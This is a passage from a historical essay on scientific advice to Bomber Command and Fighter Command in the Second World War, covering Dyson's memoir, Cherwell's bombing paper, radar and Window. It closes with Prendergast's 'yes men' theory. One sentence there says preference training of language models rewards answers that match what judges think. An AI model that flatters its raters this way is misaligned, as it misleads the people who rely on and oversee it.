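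Nobody ran this trial. The proposal went against a cherished belief that gallant gunners defended their crewmates, and Dyson says Dickins never had the courage to press it on Harris. Dyson thought Harris might have listened. If so, the turrets stayed because of how Dickins expected Harris to react, and the episode is poor evidence of what Harris would have done.

The other proposal came from Mike O'Loughlin, a young man who shared Dyson's office. He noticed that about 50% of crew escaped from American bombers that were shot down, 25% from the older British types, the Halifax and Stirling, and only 15% from the Lancaster. Flying by day made it easier for Americans to find the way out, but that could not explain the gap between the Halifax and the Lancaster, which both flew at night. O'Loughlin blamed the hatch in the floor, which was 24 inches wide on a Halifax and 22 on a Lancaster. A man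 had to get through it in the dark, in a bulky suit and parachute harness, while the aircraft fell out of control.

If a larger hatch had raised the Lancaster's survival rate to the Halifax's, 70 more men would have survived for every 100 Lancasters shot down with crews of seven. It is uncertain whether two inches could make that much difference, and a note reproduced by Fred Vogels suggests that other factors, such as the Lancaster's heavier bomb load, probably played a part. But O'Loughlin did not need to be certain, because widening a hatch is a modest change and might have saved as many as one in ten of the men shot down in Lancasters.

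Dyson's accounts of what happened next conflict. In the 1979 book, O'Loughlin struggled alone for two years to have the hatch enlarged and "ultimately he succeeded". In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, another part of the 1998 interview, Dyson said that O'Loughlin had not succeeded by the end of the war. Both could be true if the Command agreed too late for the change to reach the crews. Dyson also made a stronger claim about the hatches in 1998. He put the British escape rate at about 12%, although the totals in his book give 21.3%, and he now blamed the hatches for the whole difference between the British and American rates.

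The Command kept the survival figures secret from the squadrons, so the aircrew, who had the most to gain from a wider hatch, could not use the figures to argue for one. Aircrew had influence that a junior civilian lacked. If they had known that a Halifax crew was much more likely to escape than their own, they might have joined O'Loughlin in pressing for the change.

### The case for Harris

Historians who have used the Command's files describe Harris differently. Wakelam's *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (2011) draws on the minutes that officers wrote on the scientists' reports, and argues that Harris and his staff accepted and used their advice. Terry Copp's *Bomber Command Strategy* (2017) also describes Harris as relying on the Section's analysis throughout the war.

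One of Wakelam's best examples is a report of July 1942 on 12 attacks on Essen, in the Ruhr. The scientists raised a delicate subject, the courage of the crews. They wrote that only the most determined crews pressed on to the aiming point, and that the defences there hit them so hard that weaker crews were discouraged from following. They argued that more crews would follow if the first bombs fell accurately and close together. They recommended flares, marker bombs dropped by selected crews, and more practice with Gee, a new radio aid to navigation. The officer in charge of operations replied that the Command had "proved conclusively the inefficacy of our present methods". Harris told his groups to study the report and brief their crews from it before the next attack on Essen.

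Dickins himself proposed an overhaul of tactics in February 1944 to reduce losses to German fighters, which contradicts Dyson's claim that he never raised serious questions about tactics. A committee endorsed his study, Harris agreed with it, and on 22 March, 41 days after Dickins had submitted the paper, Bomber Command sent its groups a letter describing the new tactics. But Harris's headquarters did not follow the advice when it planned the disastrous Nuremberg raid eight days later. It chose a straight leg of about 250 miles, close to two beacons where German fighters gathered, and planned no diversions. Wakelam concedes that the scientists' recommendations might have saved many of the men.

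Another of Wakelam's examples fits his argument less well. In December 1943 Harris, who wanted to limit his part in the invasion of France, asked his deputy, Saundby, for a paper on what Bomber Command could do to help. He told Saundby to emphasise that heavy bombers were usually ineffective against small targets, that railways were "an entirely unprofitable target", and that big towns were the best objectives. The scientists then calculated that destroying a 50-acre railway yard would take 110 sorties with Oboe, an accurate radio aid of limited range, or well over 1,000 with H2S, a radar carried in the bomber. The figures were useful, and there is no sign that the scientists bent them to please Harris, but they were also the figures he wanted.

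The results partly supported both sides. By June 1944 the Section could report on 11 railway targets that bombers had attacked using Oboe. The Command had sent 1.72 times the weight of bombs originally thought necessary, and four of the 11 still needed another attack. Wakelam takes this as proof that the Command could not guarantee success against such targets. But the other seven apparently needed no further attack, which is hard to reconcile with Harris's view that railways were unprofitable targets.

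Wakelam also quotes Dickins, who wrote in his history of the Section that the commanders always welcomed frank opinions, even when they had not asked for them. Gordon, reviewing Wakelam's 2009 book *The Science of Bombing*, complained that it relied too heavily on this history, which accounts for 21 of the first 30 footnotes in one chapter. An organisation's account of its own performance is not an independent measure of it, and a loyal civil servant would probably have written that sentence whether or not it was true. Gordon still thought that Wakelam's research in the original files outweighed this weakness, and his complaint does not affect the evidence from the minutes.

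Minutes are better evidence than memory for who read a report, when, and how they replied, but they are much worse evidence about advice that nobody gave. If Dickins did not press the case against gun turrets, Harris had nothing to reply to, and a historian who reads only the replies will conclude that Harris was receptive. A memoir can supply what is missing from the files, but Dyson was recalling events 35 to 60 years later, with some bitterness and knowing the outcome. His accounts of the upward-firing German guns also conflict. In the 1979 book, he wrote that the Section already had a theory that such guns explained the losses, but in *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, he said that the Section discovered them only after the war.

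The two pictures of Harris are largely compatible. Wakelam looked for cases that followed five steps, from the commander or his staff defining a problem to their adopting the scientists' solution. He found plenty, and they show that Harris would take advice on how to bomb more accurately and lose fewer aircraft. But because these cases had to start with a problem defined by the commander or his staff, they could not include questions Harris did not want to ask, such as whether bombing cities was the best use of his force.

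### Cherwell's calculation

In the 1998 interview, Dyson said that Bomber Command needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong. He said that nobody did, and that Blackett would have. In the spring of 1942, before Dyson joined the Section, Blackett had already attacked the figures used to support that strategy, and the government had chosen it anyway.

The bombing offensive was then under pressure. The army and navy wanted some of its resources, and in the House of Commons the physiologist A. V. Hill, who was also a Member of Parliament, said that most of the bombs hit nothing important. On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a short paper on what bombing could achieve by the middle of 1943. His argument ran as follows:

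1. German raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere had shown that one ton of bombs on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A British bomber would fly about 14 sorties in its life and carry three tons on each, or roughly 40 tons altogether. If all of it fell on built-up areas, each bomber would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
3. Britain would build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If only half their bombs fell on the built-up areas of the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 people, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes.
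4. People seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. There had been signs of strain in Hull after the loss of a tenth of its houses, and Britain could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns. This would break the spirit of the German people.

Cherwell had also commissioned the Butt Report, which found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking came within five miles of the target. Seven months later he assumed that half of all bombs would land on houses, because towns should be "easy to find and hit" with modern equipment. He still accepted that crews could not find a factory, so he proposed a target so large that they could miss the factory and still do damage. He treated the inaccuracy as a reason to change the target, though it could also have been a reason to doubt that bombing would defeat Germany.

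### The replies

Sir Henry Tizard, a chemist who had guided Britain's early work on radar and had quarrelled with Cherwell before the war, wrote to him on 15 April. Tizard expected 7,000 bombers rather than 10,000, and doubted that more than 25% of the bombs would land on target. He also warned that the new navigational aids would not be ready before 1943. Putting his first two figures into Cherwell's calculation gives:

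| | Cherwell | With Tizard's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons dropped by each | 40 | 40 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons landing on built-up areas | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| People made homeless | 20 to 40 million | 7 to 14 million |

The upper part of Cherwell's range exceeds the population of the towns, which left him some margin for bombs that fell on ruins. Tizard's figures put the damage at 35% of Cherwell's estimate, which would make the estimate nearly three times too high. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* quotes the better-known figures from the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow, who said that Tizard thought the estimate five times too high and that Blackett, working independently, thought it six times too high.

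The calculation has another weakness that could account for much of the difference. It counts a full lifetime of bombing, 40 tons, for every bomber built by the middle of 1943, but a bomber finished that May would have dropped only a small part of that by then.

Cherwell replied that he had made the calculation for the Prime Minister's benefit, not for statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic even if his figures were not exact. This was evasive, since he had used the figures to argue for a huge share of the country's resources. But it was not absurd, because even with Tizard's figures, between a third and two-thirds of the people in those towns would have lost their homes. The historian Max Hastings therefore describes the dispute as being about whether bombing was the best use of Britain's resources, rather than whether it could devastate German cities. Tizard thought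 that a much smaller offensive would tie up as many German guns and aircraft in defence.

These corrections did not address the fourth step of Cherwell's argument, that losing their homes would break people's spirit, for which he had the least evidence. He had used information from research by the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman into the effects of the raids on Hull and Birmingham, but they did not finish their survey until 8 April, nine days after his paper. They found anxiety, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town. Hull had lost only a tenth of its houses, so Cherwell could answer that ten times the damage might have a different effect. That was possible, but the survey contained no evidence for it.

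### Singleton's inquiry

The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, Mr Justice Singleton, to examine the competing claims. He reported on 20 May 1942 that if Russia could hold Germany on land, he doubted Germany would withstand 12 or 18 months of continuous, intensified bombing. Bombing remained a main part of the government's strategy.

Singleton had no stake in the quarrel, which was an advantage over an inquiry run by the air force or the navy. But a judge is trained to decide which account of a past event is more credible, and the ministers needed a forecast. He had no earlier campaign of this size to use as a guide. The 18 months he had considered ended in November 1943, when Harris began his main attacks on Berlin. By then Russia had held, the bombing had grown much heavier, and German arms production was still rising.

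Tizard and Blackett had the independence that Dickins lacked, and they used it, but neither could persuade the Cabinet. Cherwell had Churchill's confidence and could show him a page of arithmetic directly. Blackett now worked for the Admiralty, which wanted aircraft for the war against the U-boats, so a minister could have seen his criticism as an argument for the navy, even though he was right about the numbers. The air force also needed a strong argument for its bombers at the time. Its chief, Portal, and the Air Secretary welcomed Cherwell's paper, although both had reservations about whether they could meet its requirements.

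### Snow's version of the quarrel

Snow made the dispute famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960. He wanted to show the danger of letting a handful of men make vital choices in secret, without first-hand knowledge of the science. Jardine (2012), in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, describes Tizard as the hero of Snow's story and Cherwell, born Lindemann, as the villain. Snow said that the bombing survey showed after the war that Cherwell's estimate had been ten times too high.

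Some of Snow's details are doubtful. He said that Cherwell had promised to destroy half the houses in all towns of more than 50,000 people, and had directed the bombs at working-class homes. Cherwell's paper concerns towns of more than 100,000, gives no such figure for houses and does not mention class. Snow also said that the paper "laid down a strategic policy", but the Air Ministry had already ordered Bomber Command on 14 February, six weeks before the paper, to concentrate on the morale of the enemy population, and especially of industrial workers. Cherwell gave ministers a reason to continue and pay for a policy that he had not originated.

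Cherwell's reply shows that he, at least, disputed what Snow said everyone accepted, that bombing would not be worth concentrating on if Tizard's estimate was right. The decision was also more open to challenge than Snow suggested. Ministers made it in private, but Tizard and Blackett saw the paper and criticised it, a judge heard the competing views, and Hill attacked the bombing policy in Parliament. However, Snow recorded that people called Tizard a defeatist, which may have discouraged others from joining him.

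Later writers have also been kinder to Cherwell. Richard Langworth's *Frederick Lindemann* points out that Cherwell had brought Tizard, Zuckerman and Bernal to Churchill's attention, which suggests he was not trying to monopolise advice. A reviewer in The Spectator (1965) thought both Tizard and Cherwell could be arrogant, but that only Tizard respected and understood men of action. Cherwell's advantage in 1942 was his influence with a politician, Churchill.

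Snow's general lesson does not fit this case well. Cherwell was a physicist, so the error did not come from ignorance of science, and a minister needed only multiplication to follow his argument. The important questions were how many bombers the factories would deliver, how many bombs would hit a town, and what people do when they lose their homes. A minister with no scientific training could have asked for the evidence on each.

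### The Pathfinder force

Harris himself lost an argument that summer. The scientists had found that bombers could drop their bombs close together and still miss the target. In a method called Shaker, the first aircraft lit the target with flares, the next dropped incendiaries, and the rest bombed the fires. This did concentrate the bombing, but when the first aircraft lit the wrong place, the whole force bombed it.

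Sydney Bufton, an Air Ministry staff officer who had commanded bomber squadrons, wanted to put the best navigators and crews into a separate force that would find and mark targets for the other bombers. Harris objected that this would take the best men from ordinary squadrons and damage morale, and he preferred each of his groups to choose its own leading crews. Bufton was far junior to Harris but did not work for him, and could put his case to the Air Staff in London. Portal, Harris's superior, overruled him in June 1942, and the Pathfinder force began operations in August.

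Harris accepted the technique of marking targets but objected to the form of organisation, on which he had far more experience than any scientist. As a squadron commander in Mesopotamia in the 1920s, he had his best crew drop a crude marker for the others at night, and he had approved the Essen report, which recommended marker bombs. Once Portal had decided, Harris used the new force. In February 1943 he told Saundby to give the Pathfinders priority in new equipment. That October, in a successful attack on Kassel, 90% of Pathfinder sorties dropped markers within two minutes of the planned time.

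The average error in night attacks on German cities fell from 2,550 yards in 1943 to 1,460 yards in late 1944. It is hard to say how much the Pathfinders contributed, because crews also had better equipment by then and the Germans had lost their defences in France. Some of the most accurate attacks used a method that one of the ordinary groups, 5 Group, had developed itself. A "master bomber" flew low over the target in a fast Mosquito, marked it with flares, and told the heavy bombers by radio where to aim. The idea had started in a single squadron, which suggests that Harris was at least partly right about what his groups could do on their own.

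## Radar: joining designers to users in Britain and Germany

British scientists and air defence officers began working together in 1935, before they had any radar, and they developed the equipment and the ways of using it at the same time. Bomber Command brought in its scientists in 1941, when it already had its aircraft and most of its methods.

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and measures an aircraft's distance by timing the echo. Radio waves travel 186,000 miles a second, so an echo from 80 miles away returns in a little under a thousandth of a second. A bomber flying at 240 miles an hour covers four miles a minute, so if a report takes five minutes to reach a fighter pilot, the bomber has moved 20 miles and may have turned. To intercept the bomber, somebody has to collect the reports, discard the mistaken ones, choose which fighters to send and direct them by radio,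 all within minutes. At Pearl Harbor in 1941 the Americans had adequate radar but no effective plan for using it, according to *How Britain was saved by radar* (2000), a book review in Physics World.

### From Daventry to Biggin Hill

In the summer of 1934 the RAF practised defending Britain against its own bombers. Even in daylight, its fighters failed to intercept half the bombers, according to DeGering's *Radar Contact*. The Air Ministry responded by forming a committee of scientists, which first met in January 1935 under Henry Tizard. Its members included A. V. Hill and Patrick Blackett (Hansard, 1935), who both later criticised the case for bombing German cities.

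The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether radio waves could damage an aircraft or disable its crew. He replied in February that a "death ray" was not feasible, but that radio might detect aircraft. The ministry wanted evidence, so on 26 February (the date given by the University of Edinburgh, 2024) a Heyford bomber flew up and down the beam of the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry while Watson-Watt's team watched a receiver nearby. They detected it out to about eight miles. The BBC's signal was continuous, so they had no pulse to time and could not measure the bomber's distance. But the test showed that an aircraft reflected enough energy for a receiver to pick up, and Hugh Dowding, who ran research at the ministry, granted £12,300 for further work.

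Six people then built a pulse transmitter at Orford Ness, on the Suffolk coast. By July they were tracking aircraft out to 34 miles and correctly counting those flying in formation. In September the ministry approved £60,000 for five stations, although nobody had yet built one. This was a fairly small gamble, since the full chain eventually cost £10 million and the ministry had seen a result before each of its first two payments.

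In August 1936, before the radar stations were ready, Tizard met three RAF officers and a civilian engineer at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London. He told them to assume they would have warning of bombers 100 miles away. He wanted them to work out how a controller on the ground could guide a fighter to meet one.

He suggested a rule called the principle of equal angles. The controller draws a line from the fighter to the bomber and measures the angle between that line and the bomber's course. The fighter then flies at the same angle to the line, on the same side. The line and the two courses form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the far corner together. Each of them flies:

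distance = d ÷ (2 cos θ)

where d is the distance between them at the start and θ is the angle. If they start 40 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles, which takes 10 minutes at 240 miles an hour.

The officers made rulers for calculating the angle, and these worked well until the bombers began to change course. By the time a controller had plotted a turn, the bomber had flown on and the angle was wrong. During one trial Wing Commander Grenfell, who commanded the airfield, saw that the controller had made a mistake. He had no time to calculate a new course, so he judged a correction by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard, who had proposed the rule, now thought that experienced controllers could do much of the work by instinct. He widened the trials to more aircraft and controllers rather than treat one success as proof. Over the next year his team found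 that the best controllers could manage four interceptions at once.

### Chain Home and the control system

The radar lagged behind the methods. In September 1936 only one transmitter tower stood at Bawdsey, the research station near Felixstowe, and the first air exercise there was a disaster. Bawdsey's scientists handed the station over to the RAF in March 1937. In April up to ten bombers a day flew against the station, and its operators routinely plotted aircraft at 80 miles and once at 112.

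Radar's success created new problems. In an exercise with three stations in August 1937, two stations sometimes reported the same formation at slightly different places, which could make one formation look like two raids. There were also too many reports. A review of the exercise calculated that a person relaying plots from five stations would have to speak five times as fast as the operators sending them. A sector, the local headquarters that guided the fighters, needed only one plot a minute for each raid it was handling.

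The remedy was a "filter room", where staff compared the plots, decided which referred to the same aircraft and passed on a single position. Watson-Watt had set up a group at Bawdsey that year to work on reporting, and according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the group developed the room in close collaboration with the RAF. The filter room later moved to the headquarters of Fighter Command, which Dowding now led. From there the filtered plots went to operations rooms at the groups, which chose the squadrons to send, and at the sectors, whose controllers spoke to the pilots. The coastal stations, known as Chain Home, began a continuous watch at Easter 1939.

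*Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (Zimmerman, 2007) credits victory in the Battle of Britain in 1940 more to the processing of large amounts of inaccurate and contradictory data than to radar, which popular accounts often credit alone. It traces the origins of this processing to the air defences of the First World War. The RAF therefore already had people used to plotting reports on a map. Zimmerman also cites an official note on how to plot radar reports from September 1935, nearly two years before three stations were available to send them.

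The collaboration did much less for defence at night. According to Purbeck Radar, the Biggin Hill trials had convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day. But Chain Home faced out to sea, and once raiders had crossed the coast, the RAF relied on observers with binoculars, who were of little use in the dark. At night, a fighter pilot also had to get much closer to a bomber to see it. The reviewer in Physics World wondered why Fighter Command and the radar scientists had not foreseen the need for radar coverage over land. They introduced it late in 1940, but it became effective only in early 1941, after months of night raids on British cities. According to an official despatch in The Gazette, anti-aircraft gunners had relied heavily on sound locators, which had serious shortcomings, until late November 1940.

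### The committee's dissenter

In January 1935, before he joined Tizard's committee, Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell) complained to Churchill about its membership in a letter that the Churchill Archives Centre summarises. He called Tizard a good man, but objected that Tizard and another member, Harry Wimperis, received salaries from the Air Ministry, and that the other two members had never "had anything to do with aeroplanes". The first objection was reasonable, since the ministry was responsible for the defences that the committee was examining. The second was less reasonable, because one of those two members, Hill, had studied anti-aircraft gunnery during the First World War.

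Lindemann became a member later that year. He thought the committee gave radar too much priority, though he did not claim that it would fail. He wanted more work on detecting the heat of aircraft engines and on aerial mines, which would hang in the path of bombers. C. P. Snow, whom Chicago Boyz quotes, said Lindemann reopened the argument at every meeting. In Snow's account, Lindemann abused Tizard so savagely in July 1936 that the secretaries had to leave the room.

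Snow was not there, and his account of the later bombing dispute contains several errors, but the surviving papers support part of this story. *Catalogue of the papers of Frederick Alexander Lindemann* (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1981) lists two letters that Lindemann wrote on 10 and 11 July 1936 criticising the committee's draft report. In a letter reproduced in *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard, the chairman, said he had no objection to Lindemann discussing the work with Churchill if this produced new ideas. But Churchill had attacked the committee in writing without first asking for Tizard's views, and Tizard blamed Lindemann for supplying "ill-founded criticisms". Tizard wrote that he would enjoy working with Lindemann if Lindemann would work as a member of a team.

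Three members resigned, and by 3 September the Air Secretary, Lord Swinton, had dissolved the committee. He re-formed it two months later under Tizard, without Lindemann. By February 1937 its members included Edward Appleton (Hansard, 1937), one of the country's leading radio experts.

Removing Lindemann probably did little to speed up radar. The ministry had approved the five stations while he was a member, and Tizard had started the Biggin Hill trials before the committee broke up. Shortages during construction caused the delay that ruined the September exercise. The better argument for removing him is that Tizard, Hill and Blackett would no longer work with him, so keeping him would probably have meant losing them. The change also made room for Appleton, who knew more about radio.

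Churchill, by contrast, told the new Air Secretary in June 1938 that Lindemann had been "turned out" for "pressing more vigorous action" (Churchill 1938, *Churchill's frustration with the Air Defence Research Committee*). He said he had never seen anything like the "slow-motion picture" of the air defence committees, and complained that experiments with new types of shell were too small and infrequent to be useful. He may have been right about the shells, but he was Lindemann's friend and got much of his information from him, so his letter is not independent support for Lindemann's case.

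A rule that organisations should tolerate dissent would have kept Lindemann on the committee whatever the consequences, even if he had nothing new to say. He and his colleagues were arguing about priorities, and they could learn more about his proposals from an experiment than from another meeting. Some experiments took place. His papers include correspondence from 1935 about measuring radiation from engine exhausts at Farnborough, and comments from May 1939 on trials of small aerial mines. Neither idea became an important part of Britain's defences.

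After losing his seat, Lindemann kept writing to Churchill, and in December 1938 he accepted a place on the more senior Air Defence Research Committee. Lindemann gained the advantage over Tizard once Churchill became Prime Minister, and in June 1940 Tizard resigned as scientific adviser to the Chief of the Air Staff. In his resignation letter, which the Royal Society holds, Tizard complained of "too many advisers and too much conflicting advice".

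Lindemann was also a more useful critic when he challenged a number. Besides commissioning the Butt Report, he disputed the air force's estimate of the size of the Luftwaffe, the German air force. In December 1940 the government appointed Mr Justice Singleton, the judge who later examined the bombing policy, to settle the dispute. R. V. Jones, a physicist in air intelligence, told Singleton that the most reliable evidence was the recorded radio call signs of individual German aircraft. Jones had been Lindemann's student, but the call signs came from operators who had no part in the dispute. Jones recalled in a lecture in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 41* (2008) that the final assessment cut the estimate by a quarter.

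### The Sunday Soviets

A. P. Rowe, who had been the Tizard Committee's secretary, took over the radar laboratory in 1938. The laboratory, later called the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), moved to the Dorset coast in 1940. That year Rowe began inviting senior officers to spend Sundays there with his scientists and engineers. The meetings became known as "Sunday Soviets", after the revolutionary councils in which soldiers and workers had debated on equal terms. The participants met first in a hotel in Swanage, and later at Malvern, where TRE moved in 1942.

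Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, a much later oral-history project, says that even the most junior staff could put forward ideas. The meeting could adopt a good idea at once because the people with the authority to do so were in the room. A TRE scientist interviewed by Web of Stories remembered a "free for all" in which young people could say what they liked to air marshals. The meetings bypassed the levels of command at which bad news can be lost. An officer could tell the radar set's designer what had gone wrong in the air and hear straight away whether it could be fixed.

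These are fond memories of a famous institution, and people who spoke up and got nowhere may be less likely to have recorded their experiences, so dates are a better test of what the meetings achieved. Purbeck Radar credits the Sunday Soviets with three of Bomber Command's main radio aids, Gee, Oboe and H2S. For Gee this is wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated. Robert Dippy had proposed the idea in 1938, and TRE was authorised to develop it in August 1940, according to Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe & his Sunday Soviets*. The meetings did not produce the idea, but they may have helped improve Gee or persuade officers to use it.

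The case for H2S, the radar that showed a bomber's crew the ground below, is stronger. On 26 October 1941, two months after the Butt Report, a Soviet discussed how bombers could find their targets. The physicist Philip Dee remembered some odd results from an early radar for night fighters, and his colleagues rushed to experiment with it. Five months later, on 27 March 1942, the first Halifax bomber with H2S arrived for flight tests. But Cherwell had come to TRE in October to demand an answer, and he could get priority for whatever the scientists found. Without such a powerful backer, they might have had the same idea at an informal meeting but waited much longer for an aircraft.

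Good ideas also came from elsewhere. The Leigh Light was a powerful lamp that let an aircraft see a submarine in the last moments of a night attack, when radar was no longer enough. The idea came from a casual conversation between two junior RAF officers, according to the review in Physics World.

### German sets and German organisation

By 1936 the German firm GEMA had prototypes of two of Germany's most important wartime radar sets, Seetakt and Freya, according to Weapons and Warfare's *30ft Sound Mirror*. Seetakt was for naval guns, and British intelligence failed to notice its large aerial on German warships in 1938. Freya, for early warning, could turn to face any direction and move by road, while Britain's Chain Home depended on fixed towers up to 350 feet high. American naval researchers had also detected aircraft by radio before the Daventry test.

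Germany was slower to connect its radar sets to the people who needed them. The navy had sponsored GEMA's early work and guarded it closely, even from the Luftwaffe, which bought its own sets later. On 18 December 1939 a Freya radar picked up British Wellingtons bound for Wilhelmshaven while still far out at sea. By German accounts, officers at the fighter base at first refused to believe the report. The fighters still caught the bombers, so the delay did the Germans little harm.

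The Germans also misread British radar. In May 1939 they sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin*, carrying radio receivers, along the English coast to find out what the tall towers were for. Its crew heard only loud static, according to DeGering, and the Luftwaffe learned nothing. Chain Home's operators tracked the airship the whole way. In August 1940 bombs put the radar station at Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, out of action. Three days later Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, doubted that there was any point in attacking radar sites because, he said, none had gone out of action (quoted in the RAF Museum's *RADAR*).

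In another lecture published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society, the German historian Horst Boog blamed the Luftwaffe's organisation. The Luftwaffe had no permanent committees of scientists and officers, and nothing like an operational research section. In early 1940 its leaders stopped all research that would not produce results within a year, by which time they expected the war to be over. The armed forces sent scientists without military training to the trenches as ordinary soldiers. When the Germans later realised they had fallen far behind in radar, Göring held a contest for inventors, hoping one brilliant person could close the gap. The forces first had to release the qualified scientists, who could not solve the problem at short notice.

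Criticism had few ways to reach the top. An intelligence officer was always subordinate to the operations officer on the same staff, whose plans his reports might contradict. Boog said that after the first setbacks, Göring and Hitler no longer wanted to believe their intelligence. Hitler's secrecy order of January 1940 limited people to the information they needed for their immediate task, so an engineer who could have spotted a mistake might never hear of it. For urgent problems, Göring preferred to appoint one person with almost unlimited power, such as a "dictator" for radio valves. These appointees interfered with one another.

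More discussion alone would not have been enough. Boog contrasted Hitler's conferences, which were mostly monologues, with Field Marshal Milch's conferences on aircraft production, which were like parliamentary debates, with too many participants and hardly any decisions. Rowe's visitors could speak just as freely, but some of them could also act on what they heard.

Some of Boog's explanation is harder to test. He traced the Luftwaffe's neglect of technology to the classical schools its generals had attended, and noted that only 5% of its generals and general staff officers had technical degrees. He gave no equivalent figure for the RAF, so we can't tell from this whether the British were different. He also acknowledged that the Luftwaffe was only a few years old when the war began, that other air forces had many of the same problems, and that its tactical leadership was good.

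The Luftwaffe built its own control system for night defence. General Josef Kammhuber first put a belt of searchlights behind the coast, but bombers usually got through it before his fighters could attack. In 1941 he replaced it with a chain of radar areas, as Back to Normandy describes. In each area, controllers tracked a bomber and a fighter with separate radars and steered the fighter towards the bomber. By then the Luftwaffe's system was inflicting heavy losses on Bomber Command.

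### Window

The British device for blinding these radars was extremely simple. A strip of metal foil reflects radio waves best when it is half as long as the wave. The Würzburg radars that guided German fighters worked at about 560 megahertz, so the best length was:

300,000,000 ÷ (2 × 560,000,000) ≈ 0.27 metres

A bundle of about 2,000 such strips, dropped from an aircraft, produced an echo like a heavy bomber's. The British called the strips "Window" and the Germans called theirs "Düppel".

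By 1942 both sides had tested dropping foil to confuse radar, which the British called Window, and each held it back for fear that the other would copy it. Göring is said to have been so alarmed by the German trials that he stopped the work, including research into a defence. In Britain, Fighter Command worried about how its own radars would cope if German bombers dropped foil. Churchill later wrote in *The Hinge of Fate* (1950) that by the end of 1942 the British understood the German system and knew how to cope with it, but British bombers flew without Window for nearly seven more months.

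Each side was therefore keeping a secret that the other already knew. The British had more reason to use Window first, since most German bombers were busy in Russia and the Mediterranean. But waiting had some benefits. The British tested Window against their own night-fighter radars and learned how vulnerable these were, and by mid-1943 they expected an American set that coped with it better. The Germans were also bound to find an answer, so it made sense to save the surprise until Bomber Command could send a large force. Whether the delay was worth the crews lost in the meantime depended on how long the surprise would last, which nobody could know.

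Bomber Command first used Window on the night of 24 July 1943, against Hamburg. It sent 791 bombers and lost 12, or 1.5%. At its usual loss rate of about 5%, it would have lost about 40. False echoes filled the German controllers' screens, and the searchlights and guns that relied on radar were nearly useless. Three more heavy raids followed in ten days. The second of the four started a firestorm, and together the raids killed tens of thousands of people.

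The advantage began to fade almost at once. Losses rose to 17 of 787 aircraft in the second raid, 28 of 777 in the third and 30 of 740 in the fourth, although violent thunderstorms contributed to the last figure. On 23 August, 30 days after the first use of Window, Bomber Command lost 56 of the 727 aircraft it sent to Berlin, nearly 8%. Berlin was further away, which gave the fighters longer to attack, so this loss is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the bombers were clearly no longer safe.

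The Germans recovered by relying less on the radars that Window had jammed. Hajo Herrmann, a bomber pilot, had already been trying out single-seat fighters over burning cities, where their pilots could see bombers against the fires and searchlights. Göring now told him to expand his force. Controllers also began broadcasting a running commentary on where the bombers were heading and left the pilots to find them, rather than trying to steer every fighter to a particular bomber. Over the following months the Luftwaffe fitted its night fighters with a new radar working at about 90 megahertz. The best strips for jamming it would have been 1.7 metres long, six times the length of those the British were dropping. By the Nuremberg raid of March 1944, the German night fighters were more dangerous than they had been before Hamburg.

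The Luftwaffe had thus corrected a serious error in about a month, even though its leaders often rejected unwelcome reports. Nobody in Berlin could deny what had happened to Hamburg, and Herrmann's alternative was ready to use. But Göring's ban on research had left the defenders unprepared for a device that their own scientists had tested.

### The limits of the comparison

Britain and Germany differed in many ways besides how they treated scientists. Britain expected to be bombed, so its air force urgently needed early warning of raids. German leaders planned short, offensive wars, and Boog himself thought this emphasis on attack had kept them from preparing a strong air defence in time. Before 1940 they may simply have wanted radar less. The sea also helped Britain, because Chain Home could watch for raiders over open water, while Germany had long land borders and later had to defend much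 of occupied Europe. In the second half of the war, Germany was also fighting enemies with far greater resources, and better committees could not have made up for that.

A comparison within the RAF avoids most of these difficulties. In the late 1930s the RAF, under a single ministry, built both an effective daytime defence and a bomber force that could not reliably find a town in the dark. Fighter Command could find out on the day of an exercise whether its pilots had intercepted the bombers, and the bomber crews could confirm it. Bomber Command had no comparable check on its night raids until it began putting cameras in its aircraft.

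## Why subordinates agree with their superiors

By Dyson's account, Basil Dickins had a map redrawn to make a raid look better before his chief, Harris, saw it. He may have done this because he was afraid of Harris. But a subordinate can have a reason to slant a report even when his superior wants the truth and never bullies anyone. The economist Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced that reason to the way superiors judge work they cannot check.

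### Paying for accuracy

Suppose a manager asks a worker to find the best value for some part of a design. The harder he studies the problem, the smaller his error will be, but she cannot see how hard he studies. A fixed salary gives him little reason to work hard, so she would like to pay him for being accurate. However, she will never learn the right answer. As the economist Robin Hanson explains in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, she can only compare his estimate with her own, rougher one.

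The manager therefore pays the worker more the closer his estimate is to hers. This encourages effort, because two careful estimates of the same thing are usually close. But he can also earn more by finding out what she thinks and telling her that. This can happen even if the manager is not vain and the worker is not cowardly. Preference training, which trains a language model to give answers that judges rate highly, creates a similar incentive when the judges cannot check the answers.

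Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to stop paying for results and accept less effort in return for more honesty. He also expected firms with this problem to leave more decisions to the people at the top, since reports from below are less useful.

### A worked example

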